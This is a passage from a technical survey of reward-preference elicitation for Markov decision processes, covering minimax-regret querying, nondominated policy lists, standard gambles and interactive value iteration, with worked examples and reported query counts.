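Further linear constraints ensure that f is a possible set of visitation frequencies. In a subproblem, the planner then searches all of C for the reward function and rival policy that give f the largest regret. If that regret is larger than δ, the planner adds the pair to the list and solves the master program again. If not, f is the minimax regret policy.

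In the two-state example, let w be the weight on a, and start the list with x = 0, for which b is best. The only constraint is δ ≥ 1.6w, so the master program sets w = 0 and gives δ = 0. The subproblem then shows that b has a regret of 0.4 when x = 1, which adds the constraint δ ≥ 0.4(1 − w). With both constraints, the master program returns w = 0.2 and δ = 0.32. The subproblem finds no reward with regret above 0.32, so the search ends.

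The subproblem is the bottleneck. It chooses rewards and a rival policy together, and its objective multiplies the two, so it isn't linear. Regan and Boutilier turn it into a mixed-integer program, with yes-or-no variables for the action the rival takes in each state. Such programs can take exponential time to solve. Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that computing minimax regret with uncertain rewards is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every instance. Maximin has no rival policy, so it avoids the product of two unknowns and needs only linear programs.

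*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* introduces a Bellman equation for regret in problems with uncertain costs and transitions, and solves it by dynamic programming. The solution is exact if the uncertainties are independent. They aren't independent in an ordinal reward MDP where one unknown level appears in many states, because the adversary must give that level the same value in all of them.

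### Which reward to ask about

Regan and Boutilier tested two rules for choosing the next question. Both use the gap of a pair (s, a), which is the difference between the upper and lower limits on its reward. The first rule asks about the pair with the largest gap. The second multiplies each gap by how often the current minimax regret solution visits the pair, then asks about the pair with the largest product. Both rules set b midway between the pair's limits, so either answer halves the gap.

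Suppose one reward has a gap of 0.5 in a state that the policy visits 0.1 times (discounted), and another has a gap of 0.2 in a state that it visits 3 times. The first rule selects the first reward for a question. The second rule selects the other, because uncertainty about it can change the policy's value by up to 0.6, compared with 0.05 for the first reward.

The first rule does give a guarantee on regret before any questions are asked. If every gap is at most g, the best policy for the midpoint rewards has a regret of at most g/(1 − γ). This is because each midpoint is wrong by at most g/2, and these errors can both overstate the value of the chosen policy and understate the value of a better one. With 900 rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, asking five questions about each reward, or 4,500 in total, would reduce every gap to 1/32 and the regret to at most 0.625, about 3% of the highest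 possible value. No tutor would answer that many questions.

The second rule has no useful guarantee of this kind. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) criticizes an early version of regret-based elicitation because it did not limit the number of questions needed to reach a given bound on the loss, though it did bound the loss after the questions were answered. The support for the second rule therefore comes from experiments.

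Neither rule picks the best value of b. In the two-state example, asking whether x is at least 0.8 would settle the choice at once, but both rules set b to 0.5. *Preference Elicitation for Risky Prospects* (Hines and Larson, 2010) describes a more careful rule by Wang and Boutilier for choices among risky prospects. It computes the minimax regret after a yes and after a no to each candidate question, and weights the two by their probabilities. It then picks the question with the largest expected improvement. This rule would select 0.8, but it needs two regret computations per candidate, which is a lot of computation when each one involves a series of mixed-integer programs.

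### How many questions the tests took

Regan and Boutilier first tried the method on 20 random MDPs, each with 10 states, 5 actions and 50 unknown rewards. A simulated tutor answered every question correctly. With the second rule, the planner reached zero regret after fewer than 100 queries on average, or less than two per reward, and it had near-optimal policies before the 50th query. At the end, the intervals still had 67.8% of their original total length, compared with 15.6% under the first rule, which had therefore gathered far more information about the rewards than was needed to choose a policy.

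On the server-allocation problem from the first section, the planner needed about 200 queries, which covered only 12% (roughly 108) of the 900 state-action pairs. That is much less work than specifying the whole reward function, although 200 questions is still a long session for a person. In this application, a computer might answer some of them, because working out what a server gains from extra resources can take a lot of computation.

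The saving can be lost if the problem later changes. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* points out that a regret bound for one set of feasible policies doesn't generally hold for another. Suppose the tutor has placed x between 0.5 and 0.75, which makes b optimal in the two-state example. If action b then changes so that it always leads to state 2 instead of half the time, b is worth only 4/3 and the tie moves from x = 0.8 to x = 2/3. Her answers are still true, but the minimax regret has risen from 0 to about 0.11, and the planner has to ask her more questions. Someone who expects to reuse the rewards in many problems might therefore prefer to learn them more evenly.

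### Keeping a list of candidate policies

The planner has to recompute the minimax regret after each answer, and a tutor won't wait long for the next question. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) sped up the computation by replacing the mixed-integer program.

They call a policy nondominated if it is optimal for at least one reward function in C. This is stricter than requiring that no single other policy dominates it. If three policies are worth x, 1 − x and 0.4, neither of the first two beats the third for every x, but one of them is always worth at least 0.5, so the third is never optimal. The adversary's policy is always nondominated, because the adversary chooses the best policy for the reward function it has picked. A planner with a list of all the nondominated policies can therefore solve one small linear program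 per policy to find the rewards under which that policy gains most over the planner's own. On random MDPs with three to seven states, this took about a tenth as long as the mixed-integer version.

Regan and Boutilier built the list by adapting an algorithm for problems in which the agent can't fully observe the state. Their version, πWitness, starts with one policy on the list. It takes a policy on the list, changes its action in one state, and checks whether some reward function in C makes the altered policy better than every policy on the list. If so, it adds the best policy for that reward function. The list is complete when no such change passes this check.

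The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the length of the list, but the list can be very long. What matters most is the number of unknown reward parameters. With two reward attributes, going from 4 to 64 states only raised the average number of nondominated policies from about 3.5 to 11. With 64 states throughout, adding reward parameters had a much larger effect:

| Reward parameters | Nondominated policies (average) | Time to find them all (average) |
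|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

This is encouraging for ordinal reward MDPs, because one with six levels has only four unknown values however many states it has.

A shorter list is often enough. Let ε be the largest gap in value, over all rewards in C, between the optimal policy and the best policy on the short list. Regan and Boutilier prove that the computed minimax regret is then too low by at most ε, and that the maximum regret of the resulting policy is at most 2ε above the true minimum. In random problems with 256 states and six reward parameters, the first 500 policies brought the relative error in minimax regret below 2%. Finding them took under two hours, but the planner can do this before the session with the tutor starts. Each regret computation during the session then took less than half a second.

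However, the error always understates the regret, so the planner may stop asking questions too soon. If the list for the two-state example contains only b, the planner compares b with itself, calculates a regret of zero and stops asking, although the true minimax regret is 0.32. The 2010 paper gave no way to measure ε while building the list, so the tutor couldn't know how far to trust the result.

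Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (2011), supplied one. Each policy on the list is the best on the list in some region of C, and the error is largest at a corner of one of these regions. Their new algorithm checks the corners, adds the optimal policy for the worst one, and repeats. This gives an upper limit on ε at every step, and the planner stops asking questions only when the computed regret plus ε is small enough. In random problems with 128 states, 500 policies cut the error to well under 1% of its initial value.

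They also began changing the list during the session. Each answer shrinks C, so some policies on the list are no longer optimal for any remaining reward function. The planner drops them and uses the space for policies that matter in what remains of C.

The test used a model of COACH, a system that helps people with dementia through everyday tasks such as washing their hands. The system can wait, give prompts of increasing intrusiveness, or call a caregiver. The simulated task had 14 steps. Rewards depended on finishing the task, making progress, delays and how intrusive the prompt was, with 12 unknown parameters. The planner kept less than 5% of the nondominated policies, few enough to compute the regret within a second. It had ten seconds to revise the list while it waited for each answer.

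With a fixed list, the guaranteed regret stalled at about 18% of its initial level after roughly 40 queries, and more questions couldn't have helped. With a revised list, the planner found the optimal policy after about 60 queries, or five per parameter. It took about 12 queries to reduce the regret to 20% of its initial level, compared with almost 35 for the fixed list. Eliminating the remaining fifth took about 48 more, the same pattern as in the two-state example, so a caregiver with little time could reasonably stop at 12.

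A reward function needs few parameters when the total reward is a sum of separate parts. Regan and Boutilier's *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, a second paper from 2011, develops questioning strategies and exact and approximate planning algorithms for such rewards, and evaluates them on problems involving computing resources and assistive technology. With ten attributes that each take five values, an additive reward function has 50 entries instead of almost ten million. But the tutor has to accept that the attributes don't interact. A doctor who scores pain and mobility separately must treat a given increase in pain as equally bad for a patient who can walk and one who can't.

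### Can people answer bound queries?

None of these experiments involved a person, so the results show how many questions were asked but not whether anyone could answer them. Although a yes or no is certainly easier to give than an exact number, "is a stable week worth at least 0.8?" means nothing to the doctor until she knows what 0 and 1 stand for, and even then she has never had to consider such a question.

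Regan and Boutilier avoid this problem with the standard gamble, a familiar tool in decision analysis that lets the doctor choose between options instead of stating numbers. Suppose a critical week is worth 0 and a well week is worth 1. The doctor chooses between a stable week for certain and a treatment that leads to a well week with probability 0.8 and a critical week with probability 0.2. The treatment has an expected value of 0.8, so if she prefers the certain week, its reward x is at least 0.8.

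She does have to keep everything after that week the same in both cases, because the question is about a reward, not a value. The reinforcement learning experts in Booth and colleagues' study found it hard to separate the two, and there is little reason to expect a doctor or a caregiver to find it easier.

Another difficulty is that standard gambles assume people maximise expected utility, and Hines and Larson cite a well-known experiment in which people don't. Most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000. If u is the utility of money and u($0) is 0, then u($3,000) is more than 0.8 × u($4,000). But people also tend to prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, which means u($3,000) is less than 0.8 × u($4,000), so no utility function fits both choices.

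A common explanation is cumulative prospect theory, in which people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. If so, a standard gamble compares x with the weight the tutor gives to a probability, not with the probability itself. Suppose the doctor treats an 80% chance as if it were 65%, and her true x is 0.7. She prefers the stable week to the gamble, and the planner infers that x is at least 0.8. In the two-state example, it would then choose a and report zero regret, but its true regret would be 1.6 − 1.4 = 0.2. The regret guarantee doesn't apply because it covers only reward functions in C, and her answer has removed the true one from C.

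Hines and Larson simulated users who follow prospect theory and elicited their preferences with standard gambles. With utilities scaled from 0 to 1, there was no error in 68.5% of cases, an error of up to 0.1 in 19%, and a larger error in the remaining 12.5%. So the method often works even when users distort probabilities, but the planner can't detect from the answers when it has failed.

They correct for this by first measuring the distortion. They use a series of comparisons to find a probability p that the user weights half as heavily as 1 − p. The distortion cancels out in gambles built from p and 1 − p, so the planner can use them to find an outcome whose utility is exactly halfway between those of two others. This works for money, because there is always an amount in between. It would be hard to use with reward levels, since the doctor can't name a condition exactly halfway between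 stable and well if her scale has none.

In the conclusion of their 2011 paper on online optimisation, Regan and Boutilier suggest asking about whole trajectories or policies instead. Many details of a trajectory don't affect reward, so they propose showing the tutor a summary that counts the events that do. One such question is the first section's choice between five middle rewards and a mix of four best and one worst. It tests the same threshold as the gamble, but the doctor can answer it without weighing a probability.

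## Interactive value iteration

A planner can also work out questions of this kind while searching for a policy. In interactive value iteration, which Weng and Zanuttini proposed in 2013, the planner runs ordinary value iteration on count vectors instead of numbers. When it must compare two count vectors, it first checks whether the order of the rewards and the tutor's earlier answers determine which is better, and it queries the tutor only if they don't.

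If the tutor never makes a mistake, then in every sweep and every state the planner chooses the action it would have chosen if it had known her reward values from the start, apart from ties. It therefore has the same guarantees as ordinary value iteration.

In interactive value iteration, the tutor answers questions during planning. If she answered them all beforehand, they would have to be chosen without knowing which rewards matter. The algorithm keeps one count vector per state. The alternative is to find every undominated policy and then have the tutor choose one, but Weng (2017), in *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making*, points out that the number of such policies can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

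### The algorithm

The planner represents what it knows about the reward values u1, ..., uk by the admissible reward set C. At the start, C contains every assignment that respects the order, with the worst level fixed at 0 and the best at 1:

0 = u1 ≤ u2 ≤ ... ≤ uk = 1

Every state begins with a count vector of zeros. In each sweep, the planner goes through the states and computes a new vector for every action:

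N(s, a) = e(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) N(s′)

For each action in a state, interactive value iteration computes a vector by adding the reward level for the current step to the discounted counts that the previous sweep found for the next states. The planner then has to pick the best of these vectors, whereas ordinary value iteration would compare numbers.

It compares two vectors N and N′ by the cheapest means available. Dominance comes first, because it only takes a few additions. If neither vector dominates the other, the planner solves a linear program:

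minimise (N1 − N′1)u1 + ... + (Nk − N′k)uk

subject to (u1, ..., uk) being in C

The minimum is the worst that N can do against N′ under any reward values still possible. If it is zero or more, N is at least as good as N′ and the planner keeps N. If it is negative, the planner swaps the two vectors and solves the program again. If both minima are negative, N is better under some values in C and N′ is better under others, so the planner has to ask the tutor.

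If the tutor chooses N over N′, the planner adds the inequality (N1 − N′1)u1 + ... + (Nk − N′k)uk ≥ 0 to C. If she is indifferent, she can choose either vector, because the inequality also allows their values to be equal.

```
C ← all (u1, ..., uk) with 0 = u1 ≤ u2 ≤ ... ≤ uk = 1
N(s) ← (0, ..., 0) for every state s
repeat
    for every state s
        best ← (0, ..., 0)
        for every action a
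            new ← e(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) N(s′)
            if dominance or the linear program settles the comparison
                best ← the better of best and new
            else
                ask the tutor to choose between best and new
                best ← the vector she chose
                add the matching inequality to C
        M(s) ← best, and π(s) ← the action that produced it
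    change ← the largest difference between M and N
    N ← M
until change < ε
return π
```

The linear program has only k − 2 unknowns, regardless of how many states the MDP has. Its constraints are the order of the levels and one inequality for each of the tutor's answers. A computer solves such a program almost instantly, whereas the regret computations of the previous section needed mixed-integer programs.

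Linear programs can't enforce a strict order such as u1 < u2, so in their later work on unreliable tutors, Weng and colleagues require neighbouring levels to differ by at least a small number η. This number must be very small if the tutor nearly refuses some trade-offs. In the earlier hospital example, "ill" and "well" were only 0.00005 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, so setting η to 0.001 would have excluded the doctor's true preferences before she answered any questions.

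### How one answer settles other comparisons

With three reward levels, C is a range of values for the middle reward. With four, C is a triangle, and we can see how the tutor's answer about one pair of vectors also settles the comparison of another pair.

Suppose a patient's week can be critical, poor, stable or well, with values 0, u2, u3 and 1. The planner asks the doctor whether she would rather the patient have one poor week and one well week, or two stable weeks. She chooses the first, so u2 + 1 ≥ 2u3, which rules out half of the triangle of possible values, 0 ≤ u2 ≤ u3 ≤ 1.

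Later the planner has to compare two poor and two well weeks with one critical and three stable weeks. Dominance doesn't decide between them, because the first option has more well weeks but fewer weeks that are stable or better. The linear program minimises 2u2 + 2 − 3u3. Before her answer the minimum was −1, at u2 = 0 and u3 = 1. Her answer ruled out that corner, and the minimum is now 0.5, at u2 = 0 and u3 = 0.5. Since this is positive, the planner takes the first option without asking her.

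The doctor could have reached the same conclusion herself. If one poor and one well week are at least as good as two stable weeks, then two poor and two well weeks are at least as good as four stable weeks, which are better than three stable weeks and one critical week. The linear program finds every conclusion of this kind, including those that combine dozens of answers.

The planner could also start from a ranking of whole trajectories instead of single rewards. Weng notes that in a navigation problem, it may be hard to rank individual moves but easy to rank whole routes. He shows that a ranking of k trajectories can replace a ranking of k reward levels, provided that no trajectory's count vector is a weighted sum of the others. To test for dominance, the planner first has to rewrite each reward level as a combination of the ranked trajectories.

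### The two-state example

In the two-state example (with γ = 0.5), action a earns the middle reward, r2, while b earns the best reward, r3, but risks a step in state 2 that earns the worst reward, r1. Action b is optimal when the middle reward's value x is below 0.8. State 2 has only one action, so all the comparisons take place in state 1.

| Sweep | Counts for a | Counts for b | b is at least as good if |
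|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r2 | r3 | always |
| 2 | r2 + 0.5 r3 | 0.25 r1 + 1.25 r3 | x ≤ 0.75 |
| 3, if b won sweep 2 | 0.125 r1 + r2 + 0.625 r3 | 0.3125 r1 + 1.4375 r3 | x ≤ 0.8125 |
| 3, if a won sweep 2 | 1.5 r2 + 0.25 r3 | 0.25 r1 + 0.25 r2 + 1.25 r3 | x ≤ 0.8 |

The first sweep needs no query because r3 dominates r2. In the second sweep, neither vector dominates and C still allows any x from 0 to 1, so the planner asks the tutor to compare 1.25 r3 + 0.25 r1 with r2 + 0.5 r3. Subtracting 0.5 r3 from both sides and multiplying by four reduces this to a choice between three of the best reward plus one of the worst, and four of the middle one.

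If the tutor prefers the three best rewards and one worst, x is at most 0.75. The third sweep depends on whether x is at most 0.8125, which follows from her answer. The thresholds in later sweeps are about 0.797, 0.801 and so on, approaching 0.8 from alternate sides. They are all above 0.75, so the planner asks the tutor no more questions and returns b.

If she prefers the four middle rewards, x is at least 0.75 and the third sweep requires one more query. With the shared parts removed, she chooses between four best rewards plus one worst, and five middle ones. The planner has now found the decisive question from the first section by itself. From then on, the options in every sweep tie at exactly x = 0.8, so her second answer settles all the remaining comparisons.

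When x is between 0.75 and 0.8, her first answer favours a, although b is better in the long run. The second sweep covers only two steps. With one step left, the agent earns the best reward, 1, in state 1 and 0 in state 2, a difference of 1. Over an endless future, the difference between the two states under b is only 0.8, so the two-step calculation makes b look riskier than it is. Her answer does no lasting harm, because x is in fact at least 0.75 and the next question reverses the choice.

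So the tutor answers at most two questions, whatever x is. The midpoint bound queries of the previous section took four questions to reach zero regret for x = 0.82 and eight for x = 0.801. Interactive value iteration needs fewer here because its questions come from comparisons between actions, whereas the midpoints don't depend on where the decision changes.

On the other hand, interactive value iteration queries the tutor about every comparison it can't settle, even if the two actions are almost equally good. After the tutor's first answer in favour of the middle rewards, minimax regret is only 0.08, so a planner that tolerated a loss of 0.1 would stop there. Interactive value iteration also provides no estimate of how much its current policy might lose if the tutor gives up halfway. Computing minimax regret over C would provide one, but that requires the heavy computation the algorithm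 otherwise avoids.

### A polynomial limit on the number of questions

Weng and Zanuttini prove that the number of queries the planner needs to find an optimal policy is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. We can get such a bound by multiplying the number of comparisons in a sweep by the number of sweeps.

With n states and m actions, a sweep makes at most n(m − 1) comparisons that could require the tutor. (The comparison with the initial vector of zeros never does.)

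The number of sweeps depends on how fast value iteration converges. RL Theory's *Value Iteration and Our First Lower Bound* uses the fact that adding a constant c to the value of every state before a sweep adds γc to the values after it. Raising the values before a sweep also never lowers the values after it. So if all the values are within c of the correct ones, they are within γc after another sweep. With rewards between 0 and 1, the initial values of zero are wrong by at most 1/(1 − γ), so the error after T sweeps is at most γ^T/(1 − γ).

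The policy chosen in sweep T relies on the values from the sweep before. Their error can mislead the planner at every step, and those losses add up over time, so in total the policy loses at most

2γ^T/(1 − γ)²

The table shows the number of sweeps needed to bring this below 1% of the highest possible value, and the resulting limit on queries for an MDP with 100 states and 5 actions.

| γ | Sweeps | Limit on queries |
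|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 3,600 |
| 0.95 | 162 | 64,800 |
| 0.99 | 986 | 394,400 |

Greater accuracy requires comparatively few extra sweeps. At γ = 0.95, a tenfold reduction in the permitted loss adds only about 45. Moving γ closer to 1 can require many more, because the number of sweeps grows slightly faster than 1/(1 − γ). Changing γ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds one digit to the problem's description but multiplies the number of sweeps by more than ten, so "polynomial" here means polynomial for a fixed γ.

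To guarantee an exactly optimal policy, the planner must run until the error is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best. That gap can be tiny, but it has a lower bound if the rewards and probabilities have a limited number of digits. Each sweep removes a fixed share of the error, so the number of sweeps is still polynomial for a fixed γ.

In practice one answer often settles many comparisons, so the planner should need far fewer queries than the limit allows, though this isn't guaranteed. *Oracle-based Algorithms for Optimizing Sophisticated Decision Criteria* (Gilbert, 2017) gives an example in which the planner must ask a new question in every sweep after the first. The tutor's values for four reward levels are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1, and γ is 1/3. One action earns 0.8 now and 0 at every later step. The other earns 0.2 now and 1 at every later step, which is worth 0.2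 + 0.5 = 0.7, so the first action is better.

The planner picks the better action from the first sweep on, but it still has to query the tutor in later sweeps. The query in the second sweep is, in effect, whether u3 exceeds u2 by at least 1/3, and the tutor says yes. The third sweep looks one step further ahead, which raises the threshold to 4/9. Her first answer doesn't guarantee a difference that large, so the planner has to query her again. The next threshold is 13/27. The thresholds approach 1/2 without reaching it, and the true difference is 0.6, so she says yes every time. If the planner stops when no count changes by more than 0.001, she answers seven questions, although a single question about 1/2 would have been enough.

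### How many questions the tests took

Weng and Zanuttini concluded from their experiments that the method was efficient in practice. *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* reran the original algorithm as a baseline for several improvements, which the next section describes. A program answered the questions, γ was 0.95, and the planner stopped when the change between sweeps fell below 0.001. The figures are averages over 20 runs.

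| Problem | States | Actions | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs with 10 reward levels | 100 | 5 | about 80 |
| Random MDPs with 10 reward levels | 300 | 5 | about 120 |
| Sharing resources between two servers | 90 | 10 | 189 |
| COACH, prompts for people with dementia | up to 630 | 7 | 170 |

The random MDPs with 100 states needed about 80 queries, far fewer than the 64,800 in the table above. Tripling the number of states raised the number of queries by only half, while the number of reward levels had a much larger effect. This makes sense because the answers describe the reward values, and adding states doesn't add unknown values.

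With ten reward levels, there are eight unknown numbers, so 80 queries is ten per unknown. Ten bound queries about each unknown would instead have determined its value to within a thousandth. Most decisions need far less precision than that, which suggests that many of the original algorithm's queries were redundant.

On the server problem, the 189 queries are close to the 200 or so bound queries that Regan and Boutilier needed for a problem of the same size. The comparison is rough because the two tests generated rewards differently and used different stopping rules, but it gives no evidence that interactive value iteration needs fewer queries than regret-based elicitation. Any advantage would have to come from its questions being easier. At half a minute each, 189 questions would still take the tutor more than an hour and a half, and *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value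 Iteration* acknowledges that the original procedure may require prohibitive effort.

A separate test by Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy, in *Solving MDPs with Unknown Rewards Using Nondominated Vector-Valued Functions*, suggests that knowing the order of the rewards saves many questions. They ran interactive value iteration on random MDPs with 128 states and 5 actions, giving the planner only the range of each unknown reward, 0 to 1, and not the order of the rewards. Reward vectors with two, three and four entries took about 17, 41 and 69 questions, so four unordered entries took almost as many as ten ordered levels in the other test. The resulting policies fell short of the optimal value by about 0.006, 0.3 and 0.5 on average, when the highest possible value was 20.

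These averages covered 50 simulated users for each of five MDPs. The planner had to start again for every user because the count vectors it keeps are those that one tutor preferred, and they are of no use for a tutor with other preferences. A run took only five to ten seconds of computing time. That is little time for a single doctor, but it matters for a navigation service with millions of drivers, who would each have to answer the questions from the beginning.

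### What the tutor gains

The tutor only has to choose between two options, an advantage over asking her for numbers. Benavent and Zanuttini (2018), in *An Experimental Study of Advice in Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, consider it unrealistic to expect her to know the numbers whose existence Weng's theorem guarantees. A doctor asked how many cured colds would offset one death would probably make up a figure, and the planner would treat it as exact. A comparison gives the planner only an inequality and leaves everything else uncertain.

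The tutor also doesn't have to understand the MDP, because in interactive value iteration the planner predicts the consequences of actions and she only judges them. Benavent and Zanuttini study a kind of advice that sounds more natural, in which the user watches the planner's policy and says "in this state, you should do that". This is easy for a driver who knows the roads, but a doctor who advises on the best action has to predict its consequences, which may be what she wants the planner's help with.

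Benavent and Zanuttini's experiments also give some support for mixing questions with planning. In random MDPs with 20 to 50 states, the user either corrected all the planner's wrong actions at once, which took 17 pieces of advice on average, or gave one piece at a time and let the planner revise its policy in between. Fewer than ten pieces given one at a time led to better policies than the whole batch. Their planner minimised regret instead of running value iteration, so the result carries over only in part. Giving advice one piece at a time also failed on a family of diamond-shaped problems with many routes to one goal, where the rules for choosing the next piece rarely led beyond the planner's current route.

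### Fractional counts are hard to picture

A question such as r1 + r3 against 2r2 is easy to understand, but the algorithm rarely produces such tidy ones.

Suppose γ is 0.95 and the planner is in its third sweep. The doctor might then have to choose between 0.31 critical, 1.42 stable and 1.12 well weeks on one side, and 0.12 critical, 1.89 stable and 0.84 well weeks on the other. She has no experience of 0.31 critical weeks, which could mean a 31% chance of one critical week now or a smaller chance of several later. These are equivalent in the model. If she thinks of the figure as a risk, she may also distort the probability, as people do in standard gambles.

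The planner can simplify the question by removing what both sides share, which leaves 0.19 critical and 0.28 well weeks against 0.47 stable ones. Multiplying by 100 gives whole numbers, but it is still hard to compare 19 critical and 28 well weeks with 47 stable ones. Scaling up also assumes that her preferences don't change with the size of the amounts, but someone who would accept a small chance of a critical week may not accept 19 of them.

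Rounding the question helps more. The planner can ask the tutor whether she prefers two critical and three well weeks or five stable ones, which moves the threshold for x only from about 0.596 to 0.6. This introduces no false constraint as long as the planner records the inequality for the rounded question. If she prefers the stable weeks, her answer also settles the original comparison. If she prefers the mixture, the original comparison stays open only for x between about 0.596 and 0.6, and the planner could ask a finer question if that range matters.

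This works well for three levels. With a dozen levels, even the simplified question can have several kinds of week on each side, and crude rounding may change which side is better. The exact numbers become more unwieldy in later sweeps. At γ = 0.95, a reward ten steps away is weighted by 0.95^10, a fraction whose denominator is about ten trillion. No tutor can supply that precision, which the planner needs to choose between nearly equal actions.

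### Questions about a future that stops too soon

In sweep t, the count vectors cover only t steps, so the first few questions are about very short futures, even if the policy is meant to run for years. A true answer is still a true statement about the reward values, so it can't lead the planner to a wrong policy. But the question may waste the tutor's time, as in Gilbert's example.

The tutor may also answer a different question from the one asked. A doctor who hears "one stable week now, then half a well week" will wonder how the patient does afterwards. If she assumes that a patient who ends up well stays well, she is judging the value of a state instead of the rewards in the list, and her answer would put a false inequality into C. As with bound queries, she has to assume that the future beyond the list is the same on both sides. This is an odd thing to ask of a doctor, because in her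 experience one week's condition affects the next.

### Known probabilities and a faultless tutor

The planner computes every count vector from the transition probabilities, so it needs them in advance. Benavent and Zanuttini give the example of a navigation device that has data on the roads and the traffic but not on whether the driver would like to pass a canyon or stay close to rest areas. In medicine, the effects of a treatment are often uncertain too.

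If the planner uses the wrong probabilities, it applies the tutor's answers to the wrong counts, although the answers themselves remain correct because she only compares rewards. Suppose action b leads to state 2 one time in ten, but the planner uses a probability of one half. Action b is actually worth about 1.9, so the two actions tie at x = 0.95. A tutor whose x is 0.85 answers both questions correctly, but the planner chooses a, which is worth about 0.2 less than b. The error can't be detected from her answers. Weng and colleagues later adapted the method for an agent that learns from experience instead of using known probabilities.

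They also dropped the assumption that the tutor never errs, which the original algorithm needs because it treats every answer as a permanent constraint. Suppose x is 0.85 but the tutor carelessly says she prefers three best rewards and one worst to four middle ones. This answer limits x to at most 0.75, so the planner settles on b, which loses 0.1, and asks no more questions.

Later answers cannot expose the tutor's mistake as long as the planner solves its linear programs exactly. Weng and colleagues warn that wrong answers can make the admissible reward set C collapse, but the planner asks a question only when C contains reward values that fit either answer, so C never becomes empty. The planner never asks about anything that the tutor's earlier answers seem to settle, and only those questions could reveal the error.

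## Reducing the number of questions

Interactive value iteration queries the tutor as soon as it reaches two count vectors that it can't compare, even if the next action would have made her answer unnecessary. In *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration*, Gilbert, Spanjaard, Viappiani and Weng (2015) change the algorithm in three ways: it waits until it has computed the count vectors of all the actions, asks the most informative question first, and tolerates small errors in the early sweeps. Together, these changes removed more than half of the questions in their tests.

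A planner can also wait much longer, until it has a list of every policy that could be optimal. This saves even more questions, but the list can be too long to compute.

### Waiting until all the actions are known

Suppose a doctor can choose between three treatments. The first two lead to the up-and-down and steady courses from earlier, with count vectors (0.5, 0.5, 1) and (0, 2, 0) for critical, stable and well weeks. The third leads to (0, 1, 1). If the original algorithm processes them in this order, the doctor has to compare the first two, because neither dominates the other. Her answer doesn't affect the choice of treatment, because (0, 1, 1) dominates both. If (0, 1, 1) had come first, she would not have had to answer any questions. The number of questions therefore depends partly on the arbitrary order in which the program lists the actions.

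Gilbert and colleagues avoid this by computing the vectors for all the actions in a state before asking about any of them. The planner removes every vector that another one dominates. It then uses the linear program to remove any vector that some other vector matches or beats under all reward values in C, the admissible reward set. If more than one vector is left, it asks the tutor to compare two of them, uses her answer to narrow C and filters again, because one answer can eliminate several vectors.

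The planner can also finish this filtering in every state before it questions the tutor, so that it can choose among all the open comparisons of a sweep. An answer about one state may settle comparisons in others, so the order of the questions can affect how many are needed.

### Choosing which question to ask first

Suppose there are three reward levels, so that the middle reward x is the only unknown, and C still allows any x from 0 to 1. Three comparisons in different states are unresolved, and they depend on whether x is at least 0.4, 0.75 or 0.9. (The question at 0.75 came up in the second sweep of the two-state example.) If all values of x are equally likely, the answer to the question at 0.75 has a 75% chance of ruling out only a quarter of the range. The question at 0.4 splits the range more evenly, into 40% and 60%.

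Gilbert and colleagues tested three scores for ranking open questions. Each score looks at both possible answers and uses the less helpful one.

- The Q-score is the number of open comparisons that the answer would settle.
- The K-score comes from the linear programs that the planner has already solved. For an open pair N and N′, the minimum of (N1 − N′1)u1 + ... + (Nk − N′k)uk over C is negative, and so is the minimum with the vectors swapped. The score is the smaller of the two in absolute value, divided by the length of the vector N − N′. Geometrically, the question cuts C with a plane, and the planner measures how far C extends from the plane on each side.
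- The S-score comes from sampling. The planner draws 5,000 reward functions at random from C and counts how many lie on each side of the plane. The score is the smaller count.

For the three open questions, the scores are as follows (the Q-score here leaves out the question itself):

| Question | Q-score | K-score | S-score (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is x at least 0.4? | 0 | 0.32 | 2,000 |
| Is x at least 0.75? | 1 | 0.20 | 1,250 |
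| Is x at least 0.9? | 0 | 0.07 | 500 |

The Q-score picks 0.75, because either answer also settles one of the other two comparisons, so the tutor always answers two questions. The K-score and S-score pick 0.4. If x is below 0.4, that answer settles everything, but if x is above 0.75, the tutor has to answer all three questions. She answers 1.85 questions on average. So the Q-score does better in the worst case here, and the other two do slightly better on average.

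The Q-score takes far more computation than the K-score or the S-score. With N open questions, scoring one of them can require 4(N − 1) linear programs. If 100 states have three open pairs each, scoring all 300 questions can require about 359,000 linear programs before the tutor is asked the first one. The K-score needs two programs per pair, or 600 in total. The S-score needs only simple arithmetic on the samples.

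The K-score can be misleading when there are many reward levels, because it measures distances instead of volumes. With ten levels there are eight unknown values, in a known order. Suppose the planner asks whether the second-worst level is worth at least 0.5. C extends equally far on both sides of this plane, so the question gets a high K-score. But the answer is yes only if all eight unknown values are at least 0.5. If every reward function in C is equally likely, this has a 1 in 256 chance, and the S-score is about 20 out of 5,000.

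In the tests on random MDPs, all three scores saved a similar number of questions, with the S-score slightly ahead. These tests suited the S-score because the simulated tutor drew its reward values uniformly at random and then sorted them, which gave them the same distribution as the planner's samples before the first answer. A real tutor's values may be very different. The doctor who puts survival before almost everything else values "ill" nearly as much as "well", and hardly any of the samples would resemble her values.

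### Tolerating small errors in early sweeps

Value iteration starts from values that are badly wrong and corrects them sweep by sweep, so questioning the tutor to make the early sweeps exact has little benefit. In sweep t, the modified planner discards a vector if some other vector is at most e^−t worse under every reward function in C. This tolerance is about 0.37 in the first sweep, 0.14 in the second and 0.007 in the fifth. Discarding a vector this way adds no inequality to C, so a wrong guess can affect the current count vectors but does not rule out any reward function.

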